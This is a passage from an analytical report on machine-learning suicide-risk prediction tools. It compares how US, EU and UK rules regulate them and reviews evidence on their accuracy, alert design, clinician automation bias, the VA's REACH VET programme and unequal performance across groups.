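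A record-based suicide-risk score is therefore a device in both Great Britain and the EU, but it may be in a lower class in Great Britain. Under the older rules that apply there, most software is in class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis", which puts it in class IIa and requires outside assessment. The MHRA counts software as allowing direct diagnosis if it estimates the probability of a mental health condition, or of closely related symptoms, and clinicians rely on it as decisive information.

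A maker that claims class I because clinicians do not rely on its software in this way needs evidence of that before sale, and must keep checking afterwards. The MHRA suggests that the software could ask clinicians to record the other information they used, and flag cases where they went against its output. This is a good idea, though busy clinicians might type the same phrase every time. A suicide-risk score is less clearly a diagnosis than a depression score is, so its maker has more room to argue for class I.

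Developers who sell through app stores may have to meet the stricter EU rules anyway, because many stores treat the whole UK as one market. The MHRA has not yet decided how its planned device rules will classify software. According to the MHRA project page *Digital mental health technology*, a second phase of work on mental health software began in May 2026 and will run until autumn 2028.

### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

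The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant automated decisions using ordinary personal data, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act keeps much tighter limits on decisions based even partly on health data. Such decisions generally need explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. The reform therefore changes little for hospitals that use suicide-risk scores. A company that estimates mood from spending and photo counts might argue that it uses only ordinary data, but this argument is weak once its software has turned that data into information about someone's mental health.

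A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, which includes risk scoring. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could narrow or widen the protection without a new Act. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

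### One score in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company sells a score that uses hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Clinicians receive a monthly list of high-risk patients, with the main reasons for each score, and decide what to do. The likely position would be:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | Yes, but possibly under enforcement discretion | Yes | Yes |
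| Class or route | No review if enforcement discretion applies | Probably class IIb | Class I, or class IIa if clinicians treat the score as decisive |
| Outside check before sale | Possibly none | Notified body | None for class I; an approved body for class IIa |
| AI-specific duties | No general federal AI law; some state laws apply | High-risk duties from August 2028, subject to the grace period | No equivalent of the AI Act |
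| Limits on automated decisions | No general federal equivalent of Article 22 | Article 22, if clinicians draw strongly on the score | Tight limits if there is no meaningful human involvement |
| Patient's right to an explanation | No general federal right | Under the GDPR if Article 22 applies; under the AI Act only for Annex III uses | Information about significant automated decisions |

Only the EU clearly requires someone outside the company to examine the score before hospitals buy it. Outside review is right for software whose mistakes can contribute to a death, but it is expensive, and a small developer may decide to sell elsewhere first. The rule that protects EU patients from bad scores would then also delay their access to good ones.

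In all three places, regulation depends partly on how clinicians use the score. In the United States, the company has to show that clinicians have the time and information to review it. In Great Britain, heavy reliance on the score can raise its class, and in the EU it can make the score an automated decision. A company therefore has good reason to tell regulators that its score is one factor among many. If it also tells hospitals that the score will let clinicians spend less time assessing patients, regulators should ask which claim is true.

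## What happens when clinicians receive a score

The FDA's independent-review criterion and Europe's limits on automated decisions both depend on a clinician to judge whether a score is right and overrule it if necessary. A clinician can check a PHQ-9 total by adding up the item scores again, but a prediction that a patient will attempt suicide in the next 90 days is much harder to check because nobody knows at the time whether it is correct.

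### How often a high score is right

Sensitivity is the share of later suicide attempts that a score flagged in advance. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that an attempt actually follows:

sensitivity = correct flags / all attempts

positive predictive value = correct flags / all flags

A third measure, specificity, is the share of cases without an attempt that the score rightly leaves unflagged.

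In *Validation of a Multivariable Model to Predict Suicide Attempt* (2024), Papini and colleagues tested a model from the same research network as Simon and colleagues' work. They used data from 1,623,232 appointments at Kaiser Permanente Northern California for people starting outpatient mental health care. Patients attempted suicide within 90 days after 0.17% of the appointments. The 10% of appointments with the highest scores included 48.8% of those followed by an attempt.

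Per 100,000 appointments, that means 170 followed by an attempt. Flagging the top tenth produces 10,000 flags, of which about 83 (48.8% of 170) are correct. The positive predictive value is therefore 83 / 10,000, or about 0.8%. The study also gives the model's sensitivity at two stricter thresholds, which lead to these figures:

| Threshold | Flags | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed attempts | Positive predictive value |
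|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of scores | 10,000 | 83 | 9,917 | 87 | 0.8% |
| 95% specificity | 5,055 | 63 | 4,992 | 107 | 1.3% |
| 99% specificity | 1,030 | 32 | 998 | 138 | 3.1% |

The score is better than chance. A random tenth of appointments would include about 17 of the 170, and the score finds five times as many. But a clinician who saw 1,000 of these patients would receive about 100 flags, and on average fewer than one would be correct. No clinician could learn from that which flags to trust, or notice if an update had made the model worse.

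Predictive value also depends on how common attempts are. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the original paper on Simon and colleagues' model, 5.4% of patients in the top 5% of risk scores after a mental health specialty visit attempted suicide within 90 days. Those patients accounted for 43% of attempts, which implies a base rate of about 0.6%, nearly four times Kaiser's. A hospital that buys a score based on its predictive value at another hospital may therefore get far more false alarms than it expects.

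A small error in the predicted probabilities matters when the outcome is this rare. The Kaiser predictions differed from the observed rates by an average of 0.12 percentage points, while the average risk was only 0.17%.

### Whether scores should guide care at all

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms had a sensitivity of about 45%, so they missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, mostly over longer periods than Kaiser's 90 days. The team judged only three of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

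Spittal and colleagues show how the base rate limits any such algorithm by using the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Multiplying a patient's odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a high score. With a ratio of 10, slightly better than the algorithms achieved:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
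| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Clinicians mostly need to know a patient's risk over the next few days or weeks. Fewer patients will harm themselves in that shorter period, so the predictive value is lower than the last figure.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are no better than older risk questionnaires and should not decide who gets further assessment or treatment. They recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and aftercare that trials have shown to work.

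Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a score with low predictive value can still be useful, because the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care, which found that safety planning and follow-up calls could be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%. Fazel has a stake in the argument because he helped develop OxSATS, a suicide-risk calculator that critics of prediction have attacked, but the reasoning does not depend on his tool.

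By those standards, the Kaiser model at 95% specificity (1.3%) could justify phone calls but not therapy. The comparison is rough because the economic analysis concerned different patients.

*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* also argues for judging scores by their net benefit, which counts correct flags and subtracts a discounted number of false alarms:

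net benefit = correct flags − (w × false alarms)

Here w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one correct flag. If a clinic would accept 200 unnecessary phone calls to reach one patient who would otherwise attempt suicide, w is 1/200. At 95% specificity, the Kaiser score then has a net benefit of 63 − 4,992/200, or about 38 per 100,000 appointments. If the response is more intrusive and the clinic would accept only 50 false alarms for each correct flag, the net benefit is 63 − 4,992/50, or about −37, and the clinic should not use the score for that purpose.

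Even when a call reaches someone, it may not prevent an attempt. If calls prevented one attempt in five, the clinic would make about 400 calls for each attempt prevented. That could still be an excellent use of staff time, provided the calls work.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different patients in mind. A hospital can reasonably assess everyone who arrives after self-harm, and using a score to skip some of those assessments would be harmful. But a health system can't phone every outpatient, so it has to choose whom to call, and a score that finds five times as many future attempts as chance is better than no method. Where studies reported results at several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5%, which partly explains why the algorithms missed so many cases. The case for scores is therefore strongest when they are used to offer additional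 low-cost, welcome help without taking help away from anyone else.

### A trial of pop-up alerts

A score can help only if clinicians act on it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of showing clinicians a score in a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics. These clinics see some patients at raised risk of suicide, such as those with Huntington's disease, but not all of them routinely ask about it. At check-in, a model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to an interruptive or a passive alert. The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen, while the passive one only added a line to the patient's summary panel.

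The trial covered 561 patients and 596 visits. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the interruptive alert (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the passive one (4%). They documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121, so it is unclear how many of the other assessments took place. A year earlier, with no alert, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The passive alert therefore did no better than no alert, and possibly worse.

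The trial measured whether clinicians responded but did not measure whether patients benefited. It was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and the records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group during the next 30 days. Nobody can therefore say whether clinicians were right to assess the 121 patients or to leave the other 168 unassessed.

The absence of attempts suggests a problem with the predictions. The average predicted risk was just over 3%, so accurate predictions would have meant about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, and some conversations may have prevented others. But when Walsh and colleagues tested the same model in 2019 and 2020, an attempt followed only about 0.4% of predictions of 2% or more in settings without universal screening. The model was useful for ranking patients, but its risk estimates were far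 too high, and a clinician looking at one patient at a time could not see this.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Clinicians who receive too many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The Vanderbilt trial provides little evidence about this because its 71 clinicians received only 289 interruptive alerts over six months, about four each. The 42% response rate to a rare, new alert may not last if the alert appears every day.

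*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that hospital administrators and clinicians disagree about what makes an alert successful. Administrators looked at whether it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with rules or respond to safety incidents. Clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes. A suicide alert could easily meet the administrators' criteria even if clinicians dismiss it.

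Clinicians can also trust software too much, an error called automation bias. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation from software. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, as judged against an expert consensus. Wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made the choices worse.

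*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a similar result in general medicine. The 457 clinicians in the study diagnosed 73% of written cases correctly without help. Their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

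Neither experiment involved suicide-risk scores, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. Still, the results weaken the idea behind independent review, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### How well clinicians predict suicide attempts

To correct a score, clinicians need knowledge or judgment that the model lacks. Nonacs (2025), in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*, describes a study of 89,957 patients whom 2,577 clinicians at Mass General Brigham had rated as being at minimal, low, moderate or high risk. The researchers compared these ratings with models that used the 87 items clinicians had recorded during the same assessments. The table gives the AUC for attempts within 90 days, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking:

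| Setting | Clinicians' ratings | Models using clinicians' notes on the 87 items |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The comparison is a little unfair to clinicians because they had only four ratings to choose from, while a model can rank patients much more finely. Clinicians also act on their ratings, so good care for a patient they rate as high risk can make the rating look wrong. Even so, a doctor in an emergency department, where patients are at greatest risk and time is shortest, seems poorly placed to spot the model's errors by judgment alone.

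The same results show that clinicians remain essential, because the models relied on what clinicians had learned by talking to patients. Clinicians therefore seem to be better at gathering the relevant facts than at combining them into a prediction. Walsh and colleagues also cite *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, in which a model and face-to-face screening together predicted risk better than either did alone.

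Simpler models would make review easier. Hummel and colleagues report that the Dutch team at GGzE found a complex model more accurate but harder to understand, which mattered a great deal to clinicians. The gain from complexity can be small. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.858 for predicting suicide attempts within 30 days of a mental health visit, and the best combination of more complex models reached 0.866. A hospital would lose very little accuracy by choosing the model whose weights a clinician can read.

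### REACH VET

The best evidence on what happens after a flag comes from REACH VET. Every month, the Department of Veterans Affairs runs its model on everyone who has used its health service in the past two years and flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, more than 6,000 people nationally. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician who knows the patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care, tries to contact them and considers changes, such as adding a safety plan for use in a crisis. Because the flag leads to a review and a conversation, a false alarm usually does little harm.

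It took time for staff to follow the procedure. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that clinicians tried to contact 43% of the identified veterans in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021, when 89% of the attempts succeeded. (The 98% contact rate for October 2020 also counted attempts.) Clinicians did not always tell the veterans they contacted about their risk. At one facility, they recorded telling only 7% of flagged veterans.

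The programme's effect is hard to measure because people often enter the top 0.1% after a crisis and would probably improve anyway. To address this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, made three comparisons across 173,313 people. They compared the six months before and after each person entered the top 0.1%, compared that change with the change among people just below the threshold, and repeated the calculation for a period before the programme existed.

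For the share of people with a documented suicide attempt, the changes in percentage points were:

| | Top 0.1% | Just below (top 0.1% to 0.3%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During REACH VET | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The programme's estimated effect on documented attempts is a fall of 2 percentage points (−6 − (−4)). Adjusting for age and sex increases the fall to 5 points, the source of the widely quoted "5% reduction". Adjusting for only two characteristics does not usually more than double an effect, so the true size is uncertain. McCarthy and colleagues also found that the groups' trends differed slightly before anyone was flagged, even after all three comparisons. The improvement is encouraging, but a randomised trial would give much stronger evidence.

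Flagged veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The evaluation found no effect on suicide deaths within six months. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to two years and again found no effect. Its 12-month results were compatible with anything from a 6% lower to a 67% higher suicide rate. By its calculation, detecting a 10% difference would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may be saving some lives that the studies were too small to detect.

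REACH VET could not have prevented many deaths in the short term, however, because most people who die by suicide are never flagged. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the original model to five months of data from 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 patients the model placed in the top risk tier. If the programme had prevented every one of those 3.4 deaths, the monthly total would have fallen by about 2%. The model did better on attempts and deaths combined, with a predictive value of 5.2%, though 85.5% of these events occurred outside the top tier.

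REACH VET 2.0 replaced the original model in June 2025. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model identifies more cases, concentrates risk better and performs equitably across demographic groups. All the evaluations of attempts and deaths are of the older model, and better predictions may not make the phone calls more effective.

### Unequal accuracy

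A score that works well on average can work badly for a particular group. In the 2019–2020 Vanderbilt test, clinicians would have had to assess 373 White patients in the highest-risk group to find one who went on to attempt suicide, but only 176 Black patients. The figures were 256 for men and 323 for women. Flags for Black patients were correct about twice as often as flags for White patients. This could mean that the model understated Black patients' risk, in which case it failed to flag others who needed it. Only 18 Black patients and three patients from other minority groups had a recorded attempt, which is too few to settle the matter.

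The same model's performance varied even more by setting. Its AUC for suicide attempts was 0.84 in the general hospital but 0.54 in behavioural health, barely better than guessing. Many psychiatric patients have the diagnoses and prescriptions that make someone stand out elsewhere, so these features don't distinguish them from each other. A hospital that tested the model only on all its patients together would miss this failure in the department most likely to want the score.

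In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Harris and colleagues studied veterans with recent involvement in the criminal justice system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among the department's patients. These veterans made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of the top risk tier, but the original REACH VET model missed about 82% of their suicides. Retraining it for this group identified about five more patients a month who went on to attempt suicide but did not improve the prediction of deaths.

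Few tools have been made for American Indian and Alaska Native people, who face the starkest inequities in suicide, according to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024). Developers may also have to choose between fairness and accuracy. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model for firearm suicides with one for suicides by any method. The firearm model was fairer by sex and by race or ethnicity at every threshold, but the general model predicted firearm suicides better at the strictest threshold.

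Access to care affects accuracy too, because a model can learn only from visits that took place. The Kaiser model had an AUC of 0.77 for people starting treatment, whose records often contained little mental health history, while Simon and colleagues' model had reached 0.85 for mental health specialty visits. People who receive no care are not scored at all. Only 38% of the 6,392 US veterans who died by suicide in 2021 used the Department of Veterans Affairs' health service.

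Individual clinicians see too few patients from each group to detect most of these differences. Hospitals can detect them, but only if their records are complete. In the Vanderbilt trial, the race or ethnicity of 41% of patients was unknown.

### When a flag is wrong or missing

No existing score comes close to justifying detention or a police visit by itself. In the study of complex models, about 5% of the mental health visits with the top 1% of risk scores were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. A hospital that detained everyone in that group would detain about 19 people who were not going to attempt suicide that month for each person who was. An unnecessary phone call may worry a patient, but an unnecessary involuntary admission takes away their freedom and may deter them from seeking help again.

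A clinician who has just read "high risk" may interpret a patient's irritation as a warning sign and feel safer admitting the patient. Some patients Yarborough and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of outcome. Hospitals can reduce the danger by having clinicians record their own view before they see the score, and by stating in policy that the score is never a reason for coercion.

Failing to flag a patient at risk can do more harm if clinicians treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. In the Kaiser example, 87 attempts followed the 90,000 unflagged appointments, a rate of about 0.1%. The absence of a flag therefore lowered the average patient's estimated risk only from 0.17% to 0.1%. If a clinician hears a patient describe a suicide plan and puts the risk at 10%, the absence of a flag should lower that estimate to about 6%, assuming the score adds independent information. A 6% risk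 still calls for urgent help.

The developers of these models generally accept such limits. Kaiser Permanente's *Medical records, AI offer clues for spotting suicide risk* says the model was not meant to predict immediate danger, and quotes a researcher as saying that "clinical judgment remains the gold standard". An emergency doctor who sends a patient home that night because of a low 90-day score is using the score to make a prediction it was not designed for.

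### What a clinician's review can catch

Clinicians are good at spotting errors about the patient in front of them. They can see that a "suicide attempt" in the record was an accidental overdose, or that a patient has recently lost a partner or given away a gun. In the Vanderbilt trial, four of clinicians' 40 comments said the alert was inappropriate for the patient. HARBOR matched the correct score in only 56% of months from new patients. Because it gives no reasons for its scores, a clinician would have to repeat the whole assessment to find the mistakes.

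Clinicians who check a flag by asking the patient can end up dismissing a correct one if the patient denies suicidal thoughts. McCarthy reports that in one Veterans Affairs analysis, 72% of suicides were among patients who had denied suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. A denial should therefore not automatically cancel a high score.

A clinician's review does not help patients the software never flags, and it cannot show that predicted risks are several times too high or that a model fails in one department. To find these problems, hospitals and developers have to follow up everyone the software scored, including unflagged patients and those whose alerts clinicians dismissed, and compare the results by setting, sex and race. Rules that rely on the clinician's review do not ensure that this follow-up happens.
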